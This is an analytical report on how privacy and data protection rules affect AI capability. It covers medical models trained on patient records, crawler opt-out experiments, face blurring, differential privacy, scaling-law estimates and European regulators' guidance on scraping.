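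Patient data is already scarce at this scale. Waxler and colleagues found that a model of this kind makes the best use of compute with about 1,000 training tokens per weight, compared with around 20 for language models in DeepMind's 2022 scaling study. Their 136 billion training tokens were thus enough for a model with about 136 million weights. Comet-L has a billion weights and trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, so it must have gone through the same records about twelve times. It still outperformed the smaller versions. Waxler and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy would fall with half as many patients, but a law that removed half the patients from the data would matter more here than the loss of Europeans' Facebook posts did to Meta.

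American law puts few obstacles in the way of training medical AI on patient records. Hospitals can share de-identified records for research without patients' consent, because the privacy rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, no longer applies to them. Hospitals can de-identify records by removing 18 kinds of identifier or by having an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

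Access rules as well as privacy law limit who can use Cosmos. According to Epic's *About Cosmos*, only people affiliated with a participating organisation can use the data directly, and nobody can buy access. An American start-up without such a partner therefore cannot use the data directly either.

Epic has since renamed the model Curiosity. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that 20 healthcare organisations were validating it in August 2026, and that Epic plans to build it into its record software in March 2027. Researchers at Yale tested it on 3,000 patients who had gone home from an emergency department after treatment for abdominal pain. It predicted hospital admissions after a return visit better than a conventional machine learning model.

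### The English model

Foresight learns from medical histories in much the same way. Researchers at University College London and King's College London first built a version for individual hospitals, then began training a national one on records from the National Health Service (NHS). King's College London announced the national version on 7 May 2025 in *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), which put the number of patients at 57 million. The records and the model stayed inside a secure computing environment run by NHS England, the body that manages the health service. Companies supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model, according to *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides by one of the developers.

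The dispute was over records kept by general practitioners (GPs). In 2020 NHS England began collecting the coded GP history of every patient in England who had not opted out, on the understanding that it was for work on Covid-19. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said they had not known that anyone was using this data to train an AI model. Their joint committee asked NHS England to stop and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection authority. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its own data protection officer investigated, as reported in Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

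In July 2025 the privacy campaign group medConfidential, a fierce critic of the project, complained to the ICO. Its *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) argues that the records were still personal data although NHS England had replaced names and NHS numbers with codes. If a woman has given birth three times, for example, the combination of dates is almost certainly unique, and anyone who recognises it can read the rest of her history. The argument is sound, and British guidance also treats such coded records as personal data. Data protection law therefore applied to the training, though this does not make the training unlawful.

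medConfidential also objected that NHS England's independent advisers had never reviewed Foresight. The project belonged to a larger Covid research programme led by a centre within Health Data Research UK, a charity. *Incidence and prevalence of Takayasu arteritis in England*, a study of a rare disease under the same programme, sets out the usual approvals. An independent group had approved the programme's access to the data, and the programme's own board then approved each project. The dispute was therefore partly about whether approval for Covid research in general could cover an AI model that its developers promoted as a way to predict heart attacks and hospital admissions.

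In *The Adolescent Health Study*, medConfidential reports that the ICO found NHS England, not the charity, responsible for the data. By its account, the ICO also relied on NHS England's acceptance that Foresight was a Covid project. According to an August 2026 paper by the developers, which medConfidential quotes, they had trained the model on the full dataset and calculated its accuracy on Covid-related outcomes, but had not yet asked to export the results from the secure environment when the pause began. Nobody outside that environment can therefore say how good the model is. A July 2026 copy of NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still describes the project as paused.

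| | Foresight | Comet, now Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | About 57 million | 118 million |
| Medical events | About 8 billion | 115 billion |
| Period | November 2018 to end of 2023 | January 2012 to April 2025 |
| Legal footing | Personal data, for Covid research only | De-identified data, outside the federal privacy rule |
| Accuracy | No results released | Matched or beat specialised models on most of 78 tasks |
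| State in 2026 | Paused | On trial, with release planned for March 2027 |

The American data contains about seven times as many events per patient. One of Foresight's lead researchers called its data "broad but shallow" and hoped to add doctors' notes, blood tests and scans. The restriction to Covid research probably explains some of this difference, because it limited the project to a small number of datasets (Digital Health, *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes*).

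Even so, the comparison is weak evidence against data protection law itself. The law generally lets organisations reuse data for research, but NHS England had promised narrower use in 2020, and the doctors objected that the project might have broken that promise. According to medConfidential, the government authorised wider use of the GP data in 2026 through a new Direction, a formal instruction to the NHS, so it could change the restriction without amending data protection law.

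Other projects have succeeded under similar rules. In *SurvivEHR*, Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues trained a model of the same type on 7.6 billion events from 23 million British primary-care patients. Inside the EU, *Towards modeling evolving longitudinal health trajectories with a transformer-based deep learning model* (2024) used Finland's national registers, which cover more than seven million people, and trained on 3.6 million of them. Finland has fewer people than many American states, so its researchers cannot match the size of Cosmos even with everyone's records. A European model trained on that many records would need data from several countries.

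### What happened to medical research after the GDPR

Researchers often complain that such cooperation has become harder. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a Scandinavian consortium that, over three years, "spent more time ensuring GDPR compliance than on actual research activities". At a large German university hospital, researchers who wanted to share datasets shared very little, and data minimisation had made what they did share much less useful. Dutch and Austrian authorities seemed more accommodating. These accounts are credible, but people whose projects went smoothly have less reason to write about them.

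A Finnish study in the same review separated the effect of the GDPR from that of national law. Research using medical registers did not decline after the GDPR took effect in 2018, but it did after a Finnish act on the secondary use of health data. The act, which was meant to simplify access, created a central permit authority, Findata, and requires researchers to work in approved secure environments. The decline suggests that permits, fees and technical requirements can obstruct research more than the general principles of data protection do, at least in a country that already had good registers and a tradition of using them.

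The evidence on clinical trials is more contested. One study compared the number of newly registered trials in two groups of countries: the EU and the countries whose privacy laws it recognises as adequate, and countries subject to neither the GDPR nor California's law. The study fitted a straight trend line to the years from 2011 to May 2018, extended it to July 2021, and attributed the shortfall in the first group to the GDPR.

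Martin and von Grafenstein find three serious flaws in this design. First, countries with adequate laws did not all adopt the GDPR, so they do not belong in the same group as the EU. Trial numbers fell in those countries from early 2018 but only levelled off in the EU, the opposite of what one would expect if the GDPR were the cause. Second, the number of trials had fluctuated considerably before 2018, so a single trend line is a poor guide to the next three years. Third, the study did not adjust for Covid-19, which disrupted trials from 2020.

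A newer working paper, *Data Privacy Regulation and Innovation* (2025), by Sukhun Kang and Jennifer Kao, compares drug companies instead of countries. It treats companies that did more of their research in Europe before the GDPR as more exposed to the law. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unintentionally, EU Data Protections Impede Development of New Medicines*, the most exposed companies ran about 18% fewer Phase II trials (mid-sized trials that test whether a drug works) after the law took effect. Trials also took longer and were less likely to finish. Companies formed fewer new partnerships but worked more with existing partners, which hurt young firms most.

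This is a better design, because a worldwide shock such as the pandemic affected both sets of companies. Something else that changed in Europe at the same time could still explain the fall. Britain's departure from the EU, for example, forced the European Medicines Agency to move from London to Amsterdam in 2019. But the fall began immediately after the law took effect, which fits the GDPR better than later events. If Kang and Kao are right, the law led companies to test fewer drugs and so indirectly reduced the trial data from which future models could learn, but neither effect is a measure of what medical AI can do.

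Earlier American evidence comes from the economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, who studied state laws that restricted hospitals from disclosing patient information. In a 2009 paper they estimated that such laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by more than 24%. Electronic records are more useful to a hospital that can exchange them with neighbouring hospitals, and the laws reduced that benefit. In 2011 they used differences between state privacy laws to estimate the effect of electronic records on newborns. They estimated that a 10% increase in births at hospitals with such records led to 16 fewer newborn deaths per 100,000 live births.

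These results are some of the best evidence that privacy law can slow a medical technology and cause deaths. But the delay ended after Congress began to subsidise electronic records in 2009. Within about six years nearly every American hospital had them, which made a database such as Cosmos possible. In a 2018 paper on genetic tests for cancer risk, Miller and Tucker also found that the effect of a privacy law depends on what it requires. Fewer people took the tests in states that required privacy notices, but more did in states that gave patients control over who else could see the results.

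### Training without pooling the records

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without sending their records anywhere. A coordinator sends each hospital a copy of the model. Every hospital trains its copy on its own patients and returns only the new weights, which the coordinator averages before starting another round. In the standard method, larger hospitals count for more:

w = Σ (nₖ/n) wₖ

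Here wₖ is a weight from hospital k, nₖ is that hospital's number of patients and n is the total number of patients. If a hospital with 1,000 patients returns a weight of 0.40 and one with 3,000 returns 0.60, the new weight is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.55.

Federated training, in which the data stay at each institution, can lose very little accuracy compared with training on pooled data. Micah Sheller and colleagues (2020) used scans from ten institutions to train a model to outline brain tumours, and the federated model reached 99% of the quality of one trained on the pooled scans. In a 2021 study led by Ittai Dayan, 20 institutions used federated training to build a model that predicted how much oxygen Covid patients would need. Its average AUC was 16% higher than that of models trained at a single site. The records were never pooled, so the study could not show how much better a model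 trained on pooled records would have been.

Both projects involved a narrow task and a modest number of institutions. Hospitals that record the same illness differently can send conflicting updates to the shared model, and each hospital needs its own computing equipment and staff. The GDPR still applies, because every hospital processes its patients' data and needs a legal basis. Even the weights hospitals send back can reveal something about individual patients. Differential privacy reduces that risk by setting a mathematical limit on what any one record can contribute. Federated learning mainly avoids the legal and practical problems of moving records, which may be enough for hospitals in different countries.

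Another option is to train on synthetic patients. Artem Shmatko and colleagues (2025) built Delphi-2M, a model similar to Comet, from the records of about 400,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research database. They then used it to generate medical histories and trained a second model on these alone. When tested on real patients, the second model had an average AUC about 0.03 lower than the first. This loss is small but not trivial, since it is more than half of Comet-L's 0.053 advantage in predicting readmission. Synthetic records can let more researchers work on a problem, but somebody still needs real records to build the generator, and a generator that has memorised an unusual patient's history could reproduce it.

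### The European Health Data Space

The EU's main response is the European Health Data Space regulation, which entered into force in March 2025. Hospitals and other holders of health data will have to make it available for approved purposes, which expressly include training and testing AI. A researcher or company will apply to a national health data access body instead of negotiating with every hospital. The body should normally decide within three months but can take three more. Most of these rules apply from March 2029, and those for genetic and clinical trial data from March 2031.

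Patients will be able to opt out without giving a reason, but countries may override the opt-out for some important public purposes. Those given access may not use the data for advertising or to make decisions that harm people, such as refusing them insurance.

This could give European developers something close to Cosmos. It could also be open to more developers, since a start-up could apply for a permit without belonging to a hospital network. However, its central permits and compulsory secure environments closely resemble those of the Finnish system that reduced registry research. Its usefulness will depend largely on how quickly the new bodies work and what they charge.

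Developers will also have to get their trained models out of the secure environment, from which users may take only non-personal data. A model could presumably leave only if it met the EDPB's strict test of anonymity. One that had memorised patient data would have to stay inside, where hospitals could not easily use it.

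## Models trained with data left out or with privacy guarantees

The most direct way to measure how much a data rule reduces capability is to train the same kind of model with and without the restricted data. Researchers have done this by leaving out web pages whose owners refuse AI crawlers, and by blurring faces in photographs. Other teams have trained complete language models under strict data limits, but this evidence is rougher because those models also differ in other ways from the models they are compared with. Leaving out the refused pages hardly affected general knowledge but slightly reduced performance in medicine, while training with a formal privacy guarantee reduced performance much more.

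### Websites that refuse AI crawlers

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how much training text website owners have tried to withdraw. The study used archived copies of robots.txt files and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024 to audit 14,000 web domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three large public datasets for training language models. The share of tokens in these datasets that came from sites completely blocking at least one AI-related crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose within a year from under 3% to 20–33%, depending on the dataset.

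These figures overstate what any one developer lost, because a site counts as restricted even if it blocks only one company. Sites that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the text from the largest sites in C4, compared with 13.3% for sites that blocked Anthropic and 4.1% for sites that blocked Meta.

Terms of service are stricter still, and sites that supply 45% of C4's tokens use them to restrict crawling or AI use. Most crawlers ignore these terms, but a site owner might be able to enforce them as a contract. Longpre and colleagues consider robots.txt files legally unenforceable. In the EU, however, a commercial developer can lose the copyright exception for text mining if a refusal is machine-readable.

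Most of these refusals probably have little to do with data protection. The GDPR had applied for five years when blocking rose sharply in mid-2023, just after OpenAI and Google gave site owners a way to refuse their AI crawlers by name. News publishers, whose income depends on copyright, led the increase. Full blocks covered nearly 45% of the text from large news sites by April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier. But the EDPB advises developers to skip sites that clearly refuse scraping, so an experiment that leaves these sites out measures how much capability developers lose by following that advice.

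### The same model with and without the refused pages

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained three models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. They trained the first on the full FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For the second, they removed the pages of sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the number of tokens in the collection by 8%. For the third, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the text.

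| Score (%) | All pages | Without refused pages | Also without news sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average without WinoGrande | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |

The model trained without the refused pages scored slightly higher on average, but only because of WinoGrande. On the other nine tests, it scored 0.3 points lower on average. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

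The result is less reassuring than it looks, because models this small can barely do some of the tests. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%, not far below the models' 32%. On a test of common sense with five possible answers, all three models scored between 20% and 21%, about the same as guessing, so losing training data could not have lowered their scores.

The experiment also kept the amount of training text constant, since the remaining pages were more than enough to supply 100 billion tokens. It therefore shows the effect of changing the mix of text, not of reducing the amount. A developer that already uses all the text it can find would also have less to train on if it left pages out.

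Removing the news sites made almost no difference, even on questions about politics and facts that had recently changed. Fan and colleagues attribute this to republication. When they removed the refused pages, the share of documents containing a passage of about 50 words from *The New York Times* fell by only a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%. The developer loses little knowledge because other sites carry copies, but this also means that a refusal does not keep the text out of training. Some knowledge was still lost, as the score on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about *New York Times* articles fell from 28.9% to 27.5%.

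Medicine was the main exception. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens without refused pages, then gave it a final 100 billion tokens with or without the refused pages from one field. Restoring nine medical sites, including WebMD and the journal publisher BioMed Central, raised the score on PubMedQA, a test about biomedical research, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Restoring news or mathematics sites had no consistent effect on tests in those fields. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens in total, restoring the medical pages did not raise the PubMedQA score.

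The medical gap is probably real but small. The usual PubMedQA test has 500 questions, so a gain of 1.6 points is only eight more correct answers. The gain on health and science claims is more convincing, although restoring the mathematics pages also raised the score on those claims by 1.1 points, presumably by chance.

These losses also differ from those a strict data protection rule would cause. After Fan and colleagues removed the pages of sites that had opted out of crawling, news made up less of the collection and personal blogs made up more. Crawler opt-outs mostly remove professional publishers' work and leave in much of what ordinary people write about their own lives.

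### Apertus

The same institutions applied these limits to a full-sized model, Apertus (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). They trained one version with 8 billion weights and another with 70 billion, each on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. If a site refused AI crawlers in January 2025, they removed its pages from every crawl back to 2013. This cut about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest.

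The Apertus team's removal of personal data was much more limited. A program replaced e-mail addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with neutral markers. It left names in place, and the team did not apply it to mathematics and code, where it produced too many false alarms. Apertus therefore shows how much capability a model loses when its developers respect crawler opt-outs, but it provides almost no evidence about how much is lost by training without personal data.

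The team also changed the training method to stop the model from repeating its training text word for word. Using the "Goldfish" method, they left about 2% of tokens out of the penalty for wrong predictions. The model never learns to predict those tokens in that passage, so it tends to make mistakes when reproducing it. This worked even for passages that Apertus was trained on 128 times.

| Score before later training stages (%) | MMLU | Regional knowledge in 44 languages | Cause and effect in several languages |
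|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 61.6 | 54.8 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 48.8 | 61.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 65.2 | 57.0 | 69.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.9 | 50.6 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9 | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.3 | 69.7 | 68.2 |

The large version of Apertus scores well below Llama and Qwen on MMLU, but the missing pages are unlikely to be the main reason. The small version was trained on the same text and scores within two points of the Llama model of its size, while the large version is almost eleven points behind its Llama counterpart. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, too low for the large version. Bigger models can learn more rare facts, so the missing pages may still explain part of the gap.

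OLMo 2, a fully open American model, also scored higher on MMLU than the large Apertus, though it has less than half as many weights and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Apertus's lower score was evidently not due to a shortage of training text. About 40% of that text was in languages other than English, which helps explain why Apertus beats OLMo 2 on both multilingual tests in the table.

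The finished Apertus chatbot is weak at mathematics. It solved 30.8% of a set of competition problems, compared with 60.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. Unlike Apertus, most of the models it was compared with had been trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. This training requires problems with checkable answers rather than more personal data.

### Openly licensed text

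In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) used only text that was out of copyright or whose owners had given everyone permission to reuse it. This is a much stricter condition than removing the pages of owners who had refused. They gathered eight terabytes from 30 sources, including scientific papers, old books, computer code, court decisions and Wikipedia.

To test the quality of the openly licensed text, the researchers trained models with 1.7 billion weights, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. The model trained on this text beat those trained on three earlier collections of open text on every test. A model trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered collection of ordinary web pages, did best on most tests, but the model trained on openly licensed text scored highest on MMLU and on school science questions.

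The openly licensed model was clearly worse on tests of everyday common sense, such as choosing how a description of an ordinary activity continues. Kandpal and colleagues point out that their collection has few personal blogs, hobby pages and sports pages, which matter a great deal for one of these tests. This result is probably more relevant to data protection than the rest of the study, because ordinary people write about themselves on blogs and hobby sites. A rule that removed such pages might make a model worse at understanding daily life while doing little harm to its knowledge of science.

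Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models, called Comma, each with 7 billion weights. The first, trained on one trillion tokens, beat earlier models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests and was especially good at code. It had some advantage in this comparison because rivals such as the first Llama dated from 2023, and researchers had since become better at filtering text. The second, trained on two trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2.

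The amount of openly licensed text is a more serious limit than its quality. After filtering, the collection held only about 460 billion different tokens, so the longer run trained on some sources up to 16 times. Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size, on 36 trillion tokens, nearly eighty times as many, and it scored much higher on most tests.

Openly licensed text still contains a lot of personal data, for instance in court decisions, parliamentary debates and Wikipedia biographies. Kandpal and colleagues removed only e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and only from most sources.

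### Photographs with blurred faces

Image recognition offers a cleaner test of removing personal data. Researchers have long used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, to train and compare programs that name the object in a picture. Only three of its 1,000 categories are types of people, but many photographs of other things also include someone, such as a person walking the dog that the program has to identify.

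In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) used software and paid workers to find 562,626 faces, which appeared in 17% of the dataset's photographs. They trained several kinds of neural network on the original pictures, on pictures with blurred faces, and on pictures with a grey patch over each face. They repeated each run three times to reduce the influence of chance.

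Yang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the program's five best guesses. Blurring lowered this accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on average, and grey patches lowered it by 0.7 points. Programs first trained on the altered pictures also did about as well as those trained on the originals when the researchers retrained them for four new tasks, including describing faces.

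Blurring faces is an easy case for the GDPR's data minimisation principle, because the faces were irrelevant to most of the categories and the researchers could hide them without discarding the photographs. A developer of face recognition software could not do the same. Blurring also doesn't guarantee privacy, since clothing or surroundings may still identify a person.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does give a guarantee, by limiting how much any single record can change the trained model. Let M be the training procedure, and D and D′ two datasets that differ in one record. For every set S of models that training could produce, the procedure must satisfy

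Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If both were zero, no record would have any influence on the model, so it could learn nothing from the data. If ε is 2, no outcome can be more than about 7.4 times as likely with a particular record as without it, apart from the exceptions δ allows. Someone who starts out thinking there is an even chance that the record was in the training data can then become at most 88% sure by studying the model.

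To train a model with privacy guarantees, developers change how the program adjusts the weights. Ordinary training averages the adjustments calculated from a batch of examples. Private training first calculates each example's adjustment separately and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size, a step known as clipping. It then adds the adjustments together, adds random noise and updates the weights. Clipping limits the influence of any one example, and the noise hides what influence is left. The amount of noise does not grow with the batch, so it has less effect on the update when the batch is very large.

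Google used this method for VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2. Google trained the model for 100,000 updates on batches of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. The model therefore processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion. Google trained Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, on 2 trillion tokens.

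Despite this extra computing, VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The table compares it with Gemma 3 and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which reports the share of each model's factual claims that were correct.

| Score (%) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
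|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Continuing everyday descriptions | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Correct claims about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Correct claims about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

The loss was greatest on trivia, where VaultGemma answered little more than a quarter as many questions correctly as Gemma 3. One would expect this because the training method limits what a model can learn from any one passage, and an obscure fact, unlike grammar, may appear in only a few documents. VaultGemma did much better than GPT-2 on claims about AI, but GPT-2's training data is too old to cover most of the field. The two were almost equal on science.

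The privacy guarantee explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3. Gemma 3 has a newer design and learned partly from the predictions of a larger model, while VaultGemma used the data and much of the design of the older Gemma 2. Sinha and colleagues expect better methods to narrow the gap. Still, the loss of capability is far larger than in the experiments that removed data.

The guarantee is also limited because it protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. For someone who appears in ten sequences, the formal limit rises from e² to e²⁰, or about 485 million, which provides no protection. Copies of the same document also count as separate sequences. In practice, the model did better than this worst case. When Sinha and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, while every other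 Gemma model they tested reproduced some.

The GDPR does not require differential privacy, though it could help a developer show that a model is anonymous. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that European regulators overestimate the danger and may push developers to sacrifice accuracy needlessly. In one common attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Domingo-Ferrer points out that the attacker can seldom be certain, because the record may belong to somebody else with the same age, job and postcode. He also cites a review in which no attack was at once reliable, practical to run and effective against an accurate model that had not memorised its training data.

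His argument is stronger for tables of records than for language models. A passage of text can contain a name and a diagnosis together, and a model that recites it reveals both without statistical inference. But the Goldfish method also suppressed recitation, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that it did not hurt performance on other tasks. Although it offers no mathematical guarantee, it looks like a much better choice than differential privacy for a developer worried mainly about recitation.

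### What a scaling law predicts

None of these experiments shows what a large model loses when it simply has less text. DeepMind's 2022 scaling law can give an estimate, but the constants in the paper, which introduced a model called Chinchilla, were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from a chart in that paper and fitted the formula again:

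L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

L is the average penalty for poor predictions, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the penalty that would remain even with unlimited weights and text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grows. The original error has been traced to rounding and to a fitting program that stopped too early. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the DeepMind paper's main advice on balancing model size against data.

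Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. If a law removed 26% of the tokens at random from the training data of a model that size, a figure borrowed from the gap in European firms' cloud storage, the developer could accept a slightly worse model or train a larger one on the remaining text.

| | All data | 26% less data | 26% less data, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
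| Weights | 70 billion | 70 billion | 97 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 1.036 trillion | 1.036 trillion |
| Penalty due to limited size | 0.0815 | 0.0815 | 0.0727 |
| Penalty due to limited data | 0.0752 | 0.0839 | 0.0839 |
| Total penalty | 1.9739 | 1.9826 | 1.9739 |
| Training compute, relative to the first model | 1 | 0.74 | 1.026 |

With 26% less data, the total penalty rises by 0.44%, and the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token falls from 13.9% to 13.8%. A model with 39% more weights makes up the difference. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so training the larger model on less data takes only 2.6% more compute than training the original (1.386 × 0.74 = 1.026). However, each answer from the larger model takes about 39% more compute.

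Epoch AI estimated that better methods halve the compute needed about every eight months. At that rate, they would make up for the extra 2.6% in about nine days.

The answer is sensitive to the constants. With DeepMind's original, unrounded constants, the penalty rises by 0.66%, and making up for it takes 61% more weights and 19% more compute, which is about two months of progress. The delay is short with either set of constants, and it would probably be shorter still for a model with more data to begin with. At 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3, the penalty rises by only 0.19% with the new constants, though that much data is far beyond the range of the experiments behind the formula.

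### Rare and unique data

The formula counts tokens regardless of their content. This is reasonable if a law removes text at random, because the remaining text then covers nearly the same subjects. Suppose ten web pages describe a rare side effect of a drug. If a law removes each page with a probability of 26%, the chance that it removes all ten is 0.26¹⁰, or about one in 700,000.

Real rules remove particular sources of text rather than a random sample. If only ten pages mention a side effect, all of them on patient forums, and a rule closes those forums to developers, the model cannot learn about the side effect, even if the forums make up only a thousandth of the web. A larger model would not help, because the fact is nowhere in its training data. The average penalty would hardly change, and a test of general knowledge would probably not detect the loss.

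The experiments fit this account. Leaving out news pages whose publishers had refused access mattered little because other sites had copied them, while the excluded medical pages seem to have been harder to replace. Differential privacy, which weakens what a model learns from information that appears only once or twice, did the most damage to knowledge of trivia. Small languages are at similar risk because a few websites may hold much of their text.

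Hospital records are extremely hard to replace, because no other source describes what happened to the same patients. The formula also assumes that the developer has enough fresh text for a single pass, but Epic's largest medical model had to be trained on the same records many times. For such a model, the effect of losing a quarter of the patients could be much larger than 0.4%, and it would be worst for the rarest diseases.

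## How frontier developers can replace restricted data

A developer barred from using some personal data can turn to other public web pages, synthetic data, licensed archives or its own users' conversations. Data protection law applies most directly to conversations, because the company knows who its users are and can ask them for consent. It hardly applies to a mathematics problem that a program has generated. The largest developers can use all four sources, while small ones have few users and little money for licences.

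### How much public text is left

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the stock of public text written by people. It puts the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure excludes text too low in quality to train on and allows for training on the same text several times. The paper's 80% interval for when developers would be using all of it runs from 2026 to 2032.

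In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They revised the forecast after researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss. The date also depends on how much text developers use for each model. Because small models are cheaper to run, developers often train a fairly small model on much more text than the amount that would give the best result for the training budget. Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock to last until 2027 if developers use five times that amount, whereas at a hundred times it would have run out in 2025.

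The largest totals that developers have published, such as Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens (which include images and video), are still well below 300 trillion. The leading American companies keep their totals secret. But demand has grown far faster than supply. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said in 2024 that the amount of data online was growing by about 7% a year and the amount used in training by 200%, according to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*

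At that rate of growth, demand triples every year, so a law that removes part of the stock makes it run out only a little sooner. If the law removes a share f, the stock runs out ln(1/(1 − f))/ln 3 years earlier. Removing 8%, the share of English text that the Apertus developers gave up to respect crawler opt-outs, brings the date forward by about four weeks. Removing a third brings it forward by a little over four months, and removing half by less than eight months. By comparison, the tenfold range in Epoch's estimate of the stock corresponds to about two years.

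Losing restricted data matters more once developers have used all the other available text, because they can no longer replace a restricted page with an unused one. Every exclusion then reduces the total amount of training text. Developers could still build larger models on the same text, which Villalobos and colleagues think could match the gains from up to a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levels off. They expected developers to need new methods after 2030.

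### What European regulators say about scraping

European regulators have moved towards allowing scraping under conditions, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority has changed its position most. In May 2024 it warned that scraping personal data for purposes such as AI training is "almost always a violation" of the GDPR, according to Out-Law's *Dutch web-scraping guidance warns businesses of GDPR breach risks*. It also held then that a purely commercial interest could not count as a legitimate interest, which would have left private scrapers without a realistic legal basis. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled otherwise in a case about the Dutch tennis association, as the authority acknowledged in its annual report.

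A year after the warning, the Dutch Data Protection Authority treated legitimate interest as the only legal basis likely to work for training large models. But its consultation paper, *Moving forward responsibly* (2025), still estimated that the vast majority of generative models fell short of the law, mainly because of sensitive data. Developers had scraped almost everything public on the internet, including facts about people's health or beliefs that somebody else had posted. The authority accepted that sensitive data was a small part of the total but did not think that made it lawful.

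The Dutch privacy regulator published fuller guidance for developers in summer 2026, and a checklist for organisations that want to use generative AI (Digital Government, *Working with generative AI?*, 2026). It wants organisations to first check whether they can reach their goal without personal data (GRC Report, *Dutch Privacy Regulator Draws GDPR Guardrails for Generative AI*).

France's authority, the CNIL, has been more accommodating. In *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), it considers that scraping is not prohibited in itself and can rest on legitimate interest, though it has also called for a specific law. Like the EDPB, it wants developers to skip sites that refuse scraping or are aimed at minors, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *CNIL Clarifies GDPR Basis for AI Training* (2025). Some other national authorities would allow scraping for AI only with people's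 prior consent (Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France*). The CNIL has nevertheless punished the company Kaspr for collecting contact details that LinkedIn users had chosen to show only to some people.

The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 are closer to the French view. They advise developers to exclude pages that require a login and to publish a searchable list of the domains they have scraped. The EDPB also points out that a site's lack of a robots.txt file does not mean that the people on it have consented.

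One data protection rule is easier for large scrapers to meet than for small ones. A developer must normally tell people that it is using their data, but it can publish a general notice if contacting them individually would take disproportionate effort. In the EDPB's examples, a developer that collects twenty years of social media and forum posts without direct identifiers may rely on a notice, but one that collects recent discussions among 5,000 people, along with their names and e-mail addresses, must write to each of them. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that a start-up adapting a model to one profession's jargon must contact people individually when the model's original developer need not.

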